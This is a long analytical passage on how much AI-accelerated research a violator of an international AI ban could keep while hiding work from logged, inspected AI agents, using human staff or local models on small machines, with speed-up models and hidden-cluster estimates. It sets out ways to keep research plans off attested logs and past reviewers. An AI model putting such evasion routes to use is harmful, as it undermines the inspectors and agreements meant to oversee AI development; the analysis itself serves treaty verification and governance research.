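An engineer who implements a training method is in a better position than these novices, because she can spot many errors in a plan before acting on them and the work involves almost no manual skill. Computer-based tasks are closer to her work, and AI helped novices much more with those. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought it close to or above that of experts. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar split among working scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it with lab work.

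In all these experiments, people could ask the AI for help whenever they got stuck. The most striking success depended on an AI system that guided people as they worked. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes junior scientists who trained with the system for a week and whose results on one procedure were practically indistinguishable from those of experts. An engineer who works alone from an AI's plan gives up this help. If she keeps asking a logged agent for it, the log will record her questions about the work she is trying to hide.

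### Who would do the work

The staff route also needs enough staff. Scher puts the number of people able to advance the frontier at tens of thousands, but the count ranges from thousands, if it includes only the technical staff of frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company.

Plans written by AI might let a violator recruit from further down that range, perhaps even ordinary software engineers, because the agent would supply the research taste. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested something similar in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, where 573 consultants attempted data science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, but lower than professional data scientists. Afterward they were no better at answering technical questions on their own.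 A company could probably use less specialized staff if they stayed in touch with the agent, but it should not expect them to become researchers who can continue alone.

Making the research illegal would shrink the workforce much more. Scher expects worldwide effort on frontier research to fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level under a ban like MIRI's, because people would fear prison and social stigma and investors would pull out. If 30,000 people do this work now, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000, spread across all violators worldwide. Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, and it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

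The estimate also averages over very different cases. A company that broke the ban would have to ask its engineers to risk prison, and many would refuse or leave. A government running a covert project would be unlikely to prosecute its own staff, so it might keep most of the people it wanted. Under Plan A, or an agreement that restricted only automated research, the engineers might be doing nothing illegal, so the staff route would be strongest there.

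### The plan is still in the log

The biggest weakness of the staff route is that the agent writes its plan on a logged machine before any engineer gets involved. The log therefore contains the request, the plan and usually some of the reasoning behind it. Under a ban like MIRI's, the route can work only if the person or system reviewing the log judges the plan to be permitted work.

This is easier for some organizations than for others. Scher expects today's AI developers to keep running their existing models under an agreement, and sees a particular risk in organizations whose lawful work resembles the forbidden kind. Such organizations' agents would have ordinary reasons to analyze how models behave and suggest changes. A company with no such business would find it harder to explain why its agents were designing training experiments. Under Plan A, most such plans would be lawful, and an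 inspector would have to notice that the experiments the agent recommended were missing from the later records.

A violator also has to choose between speed and secrecy. A detailed plan saves the engineers work but is easier for a reviewer to recognize, while a vague one leaves the hard part to the engineers. In the one project that Si and colleagues had to abandon, the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent parts of the method, and the result would no longer have tested the original idea. Each time the engineers bring back a result, the agent can improve its next plan, but the log also gains another record of what they are doing. If they never bring anything back, the log contains only one plan, but they have to do the rest of the research at human speed.

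## How much research can laptops and small machines do?

An engineer could ask a model on her own workstation to read results and suggest what to try next, which would add nothing to the log. She could also run the experiments on the workstation. Memory speed and the quality of small models limit how much help the model can give. The usefulness of the experiments depends on how much anyone can learn from short training runs on one or a few chips.

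### Running a model locally

A model has to fit in the machine's memory. Developers often publish models with 16 bits per parameter, and people who run them at home compress them to about 4 bits, which makes them somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB, which fits in a good laptop's memory. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters, like the large version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, takes up 1,200 GB. That would fill the memory of 15 H100s and leave no room for the text the model is processing.

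Memory also limits speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read every parameter it uses. If the memory delivers B bytes a second and each token needs b bytes, the model writes at most

s = B / b

tokens a second. Suppose a machine's memory delivers 400 GB a second and the model uses 20 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, b is 10 GB and the limit is 40 tokens a second. A faster processor would not help, because it would spend most of its time waiting for the memory.

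Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but b depends only on the active parameters. The table applies the formula to four Qwen models, all at 4 bits and 400 GB a second.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory needed | Read per token | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
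| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 30 tokens a second |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3.8 billion | 17.5 GB | 1.9 GB | 210 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 6 billion | 62.5 GB | 3 GB | 133 |
| Qwen 3.8 2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1,200 GB | 47.5 GB | 8 |

Measured speeds fit the formula reasonably well. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) reports 15 to 30 tokens a second for the first of these models on a MacBook Pro and a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI. The compressed file was 17 GB, so the machines were reading roughly 255 to 510 GB a second. For comparison, Willison cites 74 tokens a second for OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol and 184 for the lighter GPT-5.6 Luna.

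Multi-token prediction can let a machine exceed the limit in the formula. A part of the system that needs little compute predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them all in a single pass over its parameters. This made the 27-billion-parameter model about 72% faster on Willison's DGX Spark. The gain was only 22% for Qwen4-35B-A3B on an Apple M5 chip, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

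### Why data-center chips do more

Data-center chips have faster memory, but much of their advantage comes from serving many requests at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it to work on a token for every waiting user. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second, so memory speed limits it to at most 335 tokens a second for one user with the 20-billion-parameter model. The arithmetic limit is much higher. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could in theory write 25,000 tokens a second if enough users shared each read.

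Real systems gain less than that. On one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, Qwen4-35B-A3B writes about 330 tokens a second for one request and about 2,660 in total for 64 simultaneous requests, oaoage reports. Each of the 64 users gets about 42 tokens a second, roughly what the laptop in the example could offer one person. Sharing helps less with a mixture of experts because different users need different parts of the model. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 256 experts and picks eight of them for each token, plus one that it always uses. If the model picked experts at random, 64 requests would together need about 87% of them at every step, so the chip would have to read nearly the whole model each time.

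A laptop can also serve several requests together, but it runs out of arithmetic speed and memory much sooner.

Even so, a laptop that writes 40 tokens a second around the clock produces more than 20 times as much text each day as its owner could read in a working day. The quality of the small model limits the research much more than the volume of its output does.

### How good the small models are

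Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model that fits on a laptop, on December 4, 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 25 points on an index that combines many tests, the highest score so far for any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). Qwen 3.8 27B and Inkling 2 Mini, which also fit on a laptop, each scored 20. Mistral Large 4 scored 26, and GPT-6 Luna, which is not OpenAI's strongest model, scored 28.

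How good a small model looks depends on the test. Le Fil IA's *Alibaba publie Qwen4-35B-A3B, modèle à poids ouverts de 35 milliards de paramètres* (2026) gives Qwen4-35B-A3B a score of 61.8 on one software engineering test, DeepSWE, but only 16.1 on another, FrontierCode-AA. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 27.1 on FrontierCode-AA, but it is better suited to a workstation than a laptop. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Willison describes running compressed versions of 72.5 and 78.9 GB on his DGX Spark.

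Benchmarks can also hide basic failures. Inkling 2 Mini beats Qwen 3.8 27B on most published coding tests and writes about 200 tokens a second on two old gaming chips. But *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports that it ranked lower than Qwen in the first independent test on real coding work, because it read the code and never edited a file. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes using earlier Qwen models in a small software business. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still would not leave the models unsupervised because they sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer chip. A model left running overnight might produce hours of repeated text.

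Small models may also need many more tokens to get an acceptable answer. In Willison's test, Qwen 3.8 27B took 21 minutes at its default setting to draw a pelican on a bicycle, writing 22,276 tokens of reasoning to produce 3,223 tokens of drawing code. With reasoning off, it finished in just over two minutes, but the drawing was worse. He also asked for a small program to draw boxes on photographs. It worked with reasoning on but put the boxes in the wrong places with reasoning off. Pedal Assist Coding reports that the same model took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet on some tasks, although its writing speed seemed reasonable.

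Still, Willison got it to work as a coding agent. It searched a large software project to explain how logins worked, and wrote and tested a short conversion script. Both skills would help a researcher understand an experiment's code or analyze its output.

PostTrainBench tests something closer to AI research. It gives an agent one GPU (a chip used to train and run AI models) and ten hours to improve an open-weight model by training it further. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% and Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8%, against a human baseline of 51.1%. Locus, a program from the startup Intology that organizes a model's research work, raised Opus 5's score to 44.7%. A team could build similar software around a small model and probably recover part of the difference.

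Willison thought Qwen 3.8 27B would have competed with the best proprietary models of a year earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% on PostTrainBench in September 2025. If Willison's judgment holds for research as well as everyday use, then as a very rough estimate, a laptop model might have scored 10% in August 2026, about a quarter of Fable 5's result.

### What an agent found with five-minute experiments

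The second job, running experiments, looks easier for a small machine. The best-known demonstration is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in March 2026. It includes a program that trains a small language model on one GPU and instructions for an AI agent that tries to improve it. The agent edits a single file, which holds the model's design and training code. It then trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improved, and undoes it otherwise before trying another. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

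The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it was not trained on. A model that predicts text better needs fewer bits.

In Karpathy's main test, the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found around 20 improvements, Fortune (2026) reports. That is a success rate of about 3%, close to Shazeer's guess of 2% for a brilliant researcher's ideas, though most of the agent's ideas were far less ambitious. The agent worked on a model with 12 layers, and its improvements carried over when Karpathy applied them to one with 24. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, his record of the project, shows that the time eight H100s needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%. But a training run at this scale takes roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP or less, at least ten million times less than Grok 4 took.

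The changes were mostly corrections that a careful engineer might have made. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent added a missing multiplier in the attention calculation, widened an attention window and tuned the optimizer. It also found that one group of parameters had no regularization, a standard protection against memorizing the training data. Karpathy had missed these problems when he tuned the code by hand, but he said the improvements were not yet novel research.

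Six days before the agent's record, Karpathy cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or about 27%, by replacing his training data with a dataset from Nvidia that another contributor had found. This was a much larger improvement than the agent's. He had tried other datasets many times without success. The published version of autoresearch does not let the agent change the data.

Karpathy's project also includes a small-scale result that did not hold on a larger model. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the agent's most valuable change in a 10.5-hour session on one H100 was halving the batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters). On a larger model, Karpathy found that doubling it worked better. Some gains from one session also failed to reappear in the next. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments against the same test data may also find settings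 that suit those data and little else.

Weaker chips make the experiments smaller still. Red Hat (2026) found that an A100, an older data-center chip, completed 384 training steps in five minutes, while an H100 completed 943. The starting score was 1.10 bits per byte on the A100 and 1.00 on the H100. On a gaming chip, The New Guard got its best starting score, 1.14, by shrinking the model from 50.3 million parameters to 11.5 million. For ordinary laptops, Karpathy suggests even smaller models and simple text that resembles children's stories. A team limited to such machines could still learn about training small models, but its results would be further from anything a frontier developer would use.

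### The agent's reasoning ran in a data center

Autoresearch is poor evidence that small machines can do the reasoning offline. Karpathy tells users to "spin up your Claude/Codex or whatever you want", and Claude and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, normally send requests to models in data centers. Red Hat and The New Guard both used Claude. Under an agreement with attested logs, a data center serving these agents would have a record of every idea and code change, even though the training ran on an office workstation.

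To keep the reasoning off the log too, the researcher would have to replace Claude with a local model. Many of its mistakes would do little harm, because a bad idea takes up five minutes and the agent then undoes it. But the local model would take longer to think. The cloud software company SkyPilot found that an experiment took about five minutes of training and one minute of setup and thinking. Suppose thinking takes up that whole minute and a local model needs 15 to 20 times as long, as in the Pedal Assist Coding comparison. Each experiment would then take 20 to 25 minutes, and 700 would take 10 to 12 days, compared with about three for a hosted agent. A faster small model, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, might remove most of this delay. A researcher with only one GPU would lose more time, because the model and the experiments would have to share it.

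These estimates assume that the local model picks equally good experiments, which it probably would not. On longer runs, the delay from slow thinking almost disappears, but poor choices waste much more time. If a better researcher's ideas succeed at Shazeer's 2% rate and a small model's succeed one-fifth as often, the model needs 250 attempts per success instead of 50. With five-minute tests, the extra attempts take less than a day. With experiments of 10^21 FLOP on eight H100s, the time per success rises from seven months to almost three years. Weak judgment therefore slows research most where chips are scarce, as they are in any small hidden project.

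### Do many small machines add up to a large one?

More machines allow more attempts. SkyPilot gave an agent 16 GPUs, mostly H100s, and it ran about 90 experiments an hour, nine times as many as on one GPU. Over eight hours it submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results. *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* says that Claude Code directed the work and that the model's score improved by 2.87%.

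The 10.5-hour session on a single H100 had improved it by 2.82% with about an eighth as many experiments. The comparison is loose because the sessions had different starting points and the single-GPU session could build on earlier findings. But it suggests that the agent had found most of the easy gains early and that hundreds of further attempts added little.

A much larger experiment gave a similarly modest result. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had two agents try to train a small model to a set standard in fewer steps. Their roughly 10,000 runs took around 14,000 hours on H200s and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. Eight H200s would need more than ten weeks to do the same work. The agents were very good at trying many settings and combining known methods. backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* reports a harder test, in which Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch mostly adjusted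 settings and recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made over several months.

With enough computing, though, agents can get further on some tasks. Locus reached 51.6% on an extended version of PostTrainBench, just above the human baseline, using more than 4,000 hours of H100 time. A cluster of eight H100s could supply 4,000 hours in three weeks. But a strong model directed that work, and running more copies of a weak model would not improve its judgment. Extra attempts help most when a test that takes little computing can reliably pick out the good ideas. This is true of ideas that can be tested in five-minute training runs, but less so of methods whose value appears only in large models.

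Karpathy hopes to have many agents share their results, in the style of SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' home computers to search for radio signals from space. adlrocha reports that the founder of the startup Hyperspace AI tried something like this, with 35 agents running 333 experiments on scattered machines. Laptops without GPUs concentrated on questions that take little compute, such as how to set a model's parameters before training starts. When one agent found a better way to do this, 23 others adopted it within hours. Within 17 hours the group had also rediscovered several methods that took human researchers about eight years to develop. The rediscovery is less impressive because language models' training data includes descriptions of those methods.

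This kind of cooperation works because each agent can run its own small experiment and send the others a short summary. A single large experiment is much harder to divide, since the machines must keep exchanging updates while they train the same model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that Rahman (2026) found it expensive but possible to train even frontier-level models across scattered small clusters, so an agreement could not rely on monitoring large data centers alone.

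## How much of the speed survives overall?

Moving research off the log gives up part of the speed-up that logged agents would provide. How much is lost depends on how fast logged research is and on which steps the agents speed up most. Most measurements come from one company, Anthropic, and they cover different things. A company can write far more code than before while its researchers get only somewhat more done. The pace at which its models improve may rise even less, because progress also depends on chips.

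### How much faster research is today

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This is the main reason code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they could without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

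The gains are largest when a person has already set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Agents have also run a more open-ended project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic still considers Claude far behind people at choosing what to work on. It judged that a later model, Claude Opus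 5, was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers.

These figures describe individual tasks and people. For the company as a whole, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had sped up research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version that METR read. There it put its central estimate only slightly under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

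In November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached that estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. After Anthropic's redactions, the main measurement they could publish came from the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

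Anthropic's researchers already had some AI help during the earlier period, so the speed-up over unaided people is probably a little larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the estimate consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying.

### From more code to faster progress

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output. The simplest version of the estimate uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use to describe how two inputs combine. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and now produce M times as much code, their output rises by

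U = M^β.

With half the time spent on coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with its assumptions. AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If 1.83 is the right correction for Anthropic, its useful code rose only 4.4-fold and its researchers' output about twofold. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project, and these may add little to the research.

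Researchers who get 2.8 times as much done don't make research 2.8 times as fast, because they share a limited supply of chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has suggested that the pace of research is roughly proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labor counts the work of people and AI together. With the same chips, 2.8 times as much labor makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times as much labor.

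Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's doubling to the speed of the researchers. Models improve through better software and larger training runs. If software alone caused the doubling, it must have been improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally, so labor must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, and notes that staff informally report about twelve.

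Anthropic had earlier judged that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He expects a 40-fold speedup of the staff to do much more than double the pace. By the formula above, that speedup would make software research more than seven times as fast.

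All of these estimates depend on what happened to the supply of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company has a strong reason to buy more computing for its researchers when they become more productive. Counting this added computing reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Suppose software research has become 2.5 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula would require 5.3 times as much labor if only labor had grown faster than before, but only 2.5 times as much labor and research computing if both had grown by the same factor.

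| What has increased at Anthropic | Estimated factor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer | 8 | Anthropic |
| Output, by researchers' own estimate in March 2026 | 4 | Anthropic |
| Output per researcher from coding agents alone | 2.5 | Kwa |
| Effective labor needed to explain METR's result | 4 to 10 | Cotra |
| Pace of software progress | 2 to 3 | Cotra |
| Pace at which models improve | 2, possibly 1.3 to 3 | METR |

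If Tadepalli is right that much of the recent acceleration came from chips, a company that moved its thinking off the log but kept using its monitored cluster would keep that part of the speedup. A group without a cluster would lose it, along with the speedup from agents.

### Adding up the steps

The current figures describe research that is only partly automated. An agreement would matter more once agents could carry out most of the cycle, so the calculation below assumes faster agents than today's. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a whole job gets when only some of its parts speed up. If step i takes a share w(i) of the time and becomes g(i) times as fast, then

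speed-up = 1 / Σ [w(i) / g(i)].

Suppose a project takes unaided researchers 100 days, with 20 spent on design, 35 on coding, 25 on experiments, 15 on analysis and 5 on coordination. These shares and the speeds that follow are illustrative.

Logged agents design, code and analyze 30 times as fast as people, and coordinate five times as fast. They speed up experiments only 1.5-fold, by keeping the chips busy and stopping bad runs early. On the staff route, a logged agent still does the design, but people do everything else. Experiments run at their ordinary speed, and coordination takes twice as long because the team has to keep its work separate from the logged systems. On the small-machine route, a local model doubles the speed of design and triples the speed of coding and analysis. The last column combines a logged agent's design with offline coding and analysis.

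| Days (rounded) | Unaided people | Logged agents | Staff route | Small-machine route | Logged design, offline coding and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 20 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Coding | 35 | 1.2 | 35 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Experiments | 25 | 16.7 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Analysis | 15 | 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Coordination | 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | 100 | 20 | 85.7 | 61.7 | 52.3 |
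| **Speed-up** | 1 | 5.0 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.91 |
| **Retained speed** | 20% | 100% | 23% | 32% | 38% |

Retained speed is the speed-up on a route divided by the speed-up with full logging. This measure overstates how much of the benefit from AI survives, because a team that used no AI at all would still retain 20%. The staff route retains only three percentage points more than that. The staff route keeps about 4% of the extra speed that logged agents provide, the small-machine route about 16% and the combination about 23%.

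The staff route saves little time because the agent helps only with design, which originally took a fifth of the time. Even an agent that produced a perfect plan instantly would leave the engineers with 85 days of work. The calculation also leaves out differences in plan quality, which will be lower if the agent never sees the results or if a small model writes the plans.

The threefold speed-up for local coding and analysis is probably generous, because small models often get stuck. The calculation also covers only one project. A company with logged agents could run hundreds of projects at once if it had the chips, while one using the staff route would run out of engineers.

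### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each cell gives the speed-up, with retained speed in parentheses.

| Assumption changed | Logged agents | Staff route | Small-machine route | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.17 (23%) | 1.62 (32%) | 1.91 (38%) |
| Agents are 10 times as fast as people at design, coding and analysis, not 30 | 4.1 | 1.15 (28%) | 1.62 (40%) | 1.86 (46%) |
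| Agents make experiments 3 times as fast, not 1.5 | 8.6 | 1.17 (14%) | 1.62 (19%) | 1.91 (22%) |
| Experiments take half of the unaided time, not a quarter | 2.8 | 1.11 (39%) | 1.34 (48%) | 1.47 (52%) |
| Local models make coding and analysis 10 times as fast, not 3 | 5.0 | 1.17 (23%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.46 (49%) |
| Secrecy does not slow coordination | 5.0 | 1.24 (25%) | 1.76 (35%) | 2.11 (42%) |

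The overall speed depends mostly on experiments, which take up almost 17 of the 20 days with logged agents. Making the agents think three times as fast therefore barely changes the total, and even agents that did everything but the experiments instantly would only reach a sixfold speed-up. If agents learn to get the same information from half as much experiment time, logged research becomes much faster and the evader falls further behind.

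If experiments take up more of the time, the evader retains a larger share of the speed, but only because logged agents speed up the work less. The evader's own speed-up also falls, from 1.91 to 1.47 for the combination. For an inspector worried about how fast a violator can go, the speed-up is more useful than retained speed, which is better suited to judging what the violator gives up by leaving the log.

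In absolute terms, evaders would get faster mainly through better local models. If a small model could make coding and analysis ten times as fast, the combination would give a speedup of almost 2.5 times, which is more than the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic. But METR measured how fast the models improve, and software research at Anthropic has probably sped up by more.

### If researchers change how they work

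Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, so that a project needs the same amount of code however fast coding becomes. Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise. Kwa shows that if its researchers had spent half their time coding and needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could at most have doubled their code output. Their output rose eightfold, so they evidently found uses for more code, although some of it may have been padding.

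Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the mix is fixed. A higher σ means that people can more easily do extra work of the kind that has become cheap to make up for the kinds that have not. Extended to all five steps, Kwa's formula for a researcher's output is

speed-up = [Σ w(i) × g(i)^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)).

This is Amdahl's law at σ = 0 and becomes the Cobb-Douglas function as σ approaches 1. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5 for coding and other research tasks. A lower value would mean that AI had made coding more than 23 times as fast and that Anthropic's staff now spent less than 17% of their time on it, neither of which seems likely.

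| Elasticity | Logged agents | Staff route | Small-machine route | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | 5.0 | 1.17 (23%) | 1.62 (32%) | 1.91 (38%) |
| σ = 0.5 | 8.0 | 1.36 (17%) | 1.77 (22%) | 2.40 (30%) |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 13.0 | 1.91 (15%) | 1.92 (15%) | 3.30 (25%) |

Every route gets faster as σ rises, because the team can rely more on what the AI does well. On the staff route, the team plans far more carefully and runs fewer, better-chosen tests. But logged agents gain the most, because they are fast at more of the steps. The share of speed retained therefore falls as σ rises, to between 15% and 25% at σ = 1.

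Allowing for substitution changes the results in practice more than any single entry in the earlier table. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, a team that combined both routes would work more than three times as fast as unaided people, even though it kept only a quarter of the speed available to logged work. The true elasticity between design and coding, or between analysis and experiments, could be quite different from the one Kwa inferred from code output.

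### Can more thinking replace chips?

The same issue arises with research labor and computing. If they are substitutes, a team with few chips can make up for the shortage by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If they are complements, extra thinking soon stops helping, because the team has more ideas than it can test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether labor can substitute for computing in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor and computing were substitutes in their basic model, but complements in a second version, which accounted for the fact that realistic experiments needed more computing as frontier models became much larger. The answer depends on whether researchers need experiments close to the size of the frontier model, and data from four companies can't settle that. The same question is the main uncertainty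 about what a small hidden cluster can do.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, argued in 2025 that a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop automated research from accelerating. Very capable AI researchers could choose better experiments, learn more from each one and work with smaller models. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them over time. Over the past decade, the number of experiments companies could run near the size of their largest models fell, but algorithmic progress did not slow.

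METR's assessment gives some support to this view. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would keep progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic has been adding chips quickly, so its progress is unlikely to show how a shortage of chips would affect research. Kwa puts the growth in computing at about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research 1.6 times as fast each year even if labor stayed the same.

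Davidson's argument concerns a developer with excellent AI researchers and a fixed supply of chips. An evader usually has fewer chips and has replaced its best researchers with people or a small model. If thinking can substitute for chips, the weaker researchers slow it down, and if not, the lack of chips does. Only a company that keeps both its logged agents and its monitored cluster avoids this problem, and it then has to explain what they are doing.

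### A hidden data center as an upper bound

Plan A includes an estimate for a much better-equipped violator, a state that hides a large number of chips before the agreement begins. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The world has around 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research, so the project has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that AI research would otherwise use. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems improve themselves so fast that people can no longer keep up.

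How much a shortage of chips slows research depends on how strongly progress responds to computing. If progress is proportional to computing raised to a power a, a project with a fraction f of the chips works at

f^a

of the full pace, assuming that everything else stays the same. Greenblatt's formula has a = 0.45. The table uses 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also includes a project with 3 million chips, which is what the world's stock would imply if inspectors missed 1.5% of it, as *Introducing Plan A* assumes. For comparison, the last two rows set small clusters against the 850,000 or so H100 equivalents that OpenAI probably used for research and training at the end of 2025.

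| Hidden H100 equivalents | Times fewer than the comparison | Pace if a = 0.3 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 33 | 35% | 17% | 9% |
| 500,000 | 200 | 20% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 350 | 2,400 | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 106,000 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The last row extrapolates far beyond anything researchers have measured. Eight chips might do better than this estimate on a problem that small tests can settle, and they would make no progress on one that needs a large training run. But even at a = 0.3, which favors the evader, a hidden cluster of eight H100s would work at about a thirtieth of OpenAI's pace.

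The slowdown would be even worse if experiment time rose in direct proportion to the chip shortage. A 200-fold shortage would then turn the 25 days of experiments in the earlier example into 5,000. A real team would avoid this by running smaller tests and dropping weak ideas sooner, which is why the powers in the table are below 1.

Plan A's covert project is a generous upper bound on what an evader could achieve with only people and small machines. With 500,000 H100 equivalents, a state could run its own strong agents and test their ideas on large models, so it would hardly need the staff route. Even so, the scenario's modelers gave such a project only about a 10% chance of building AI better than the top human experts, undetected and before 2040. They thought the agreement itself was much more likely to dissolve or seriously weaken, at about 50%.

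The bound doesn't hold for a company that tests its off-log ideas on a licensed cluster. Such a company keeps its chips, so the speed-ups of 1.2 to 3.3 in the earlier tables are a better guide. It can also run experiments that might be too large for a state with a hidden data center, but inspectors can see its experiments.

### Objections to Plan A's estimate

After the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, critics raised several objections online. The most serious one for small machines is that somebody might discover a far more efficient learning algorithm that could make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centers would then do little. One critic thought researchers would probably find such an algorithm if they remained free to share ideas, and wanted legal restrictions on publishing AI research.

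Another participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, as work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests. The scenario's modelers consider a sudden breakthrough with little computing power unlikely, since people have looked for brain-like architectures for years without success. This is reasonable evidence about the past, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI systems as good as top experts are widely available and chips are the one thing researchers can't get more of.

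A related objection is that Plan A may not slow algorithmic progress much. The plan deliberately lets AI progress come mainly from more chips, because covert projects can copy published algorithms but not data centers. One critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined a small agency trying to work out whether an Indian company had left important details out of a paper, while its rivals copied the method and the president was busy with other disputes. If he is right, hidden projects would get better algorithms from the legal companies with little effort of their own, and although they would still need chips to use them, they would need fewer each year.

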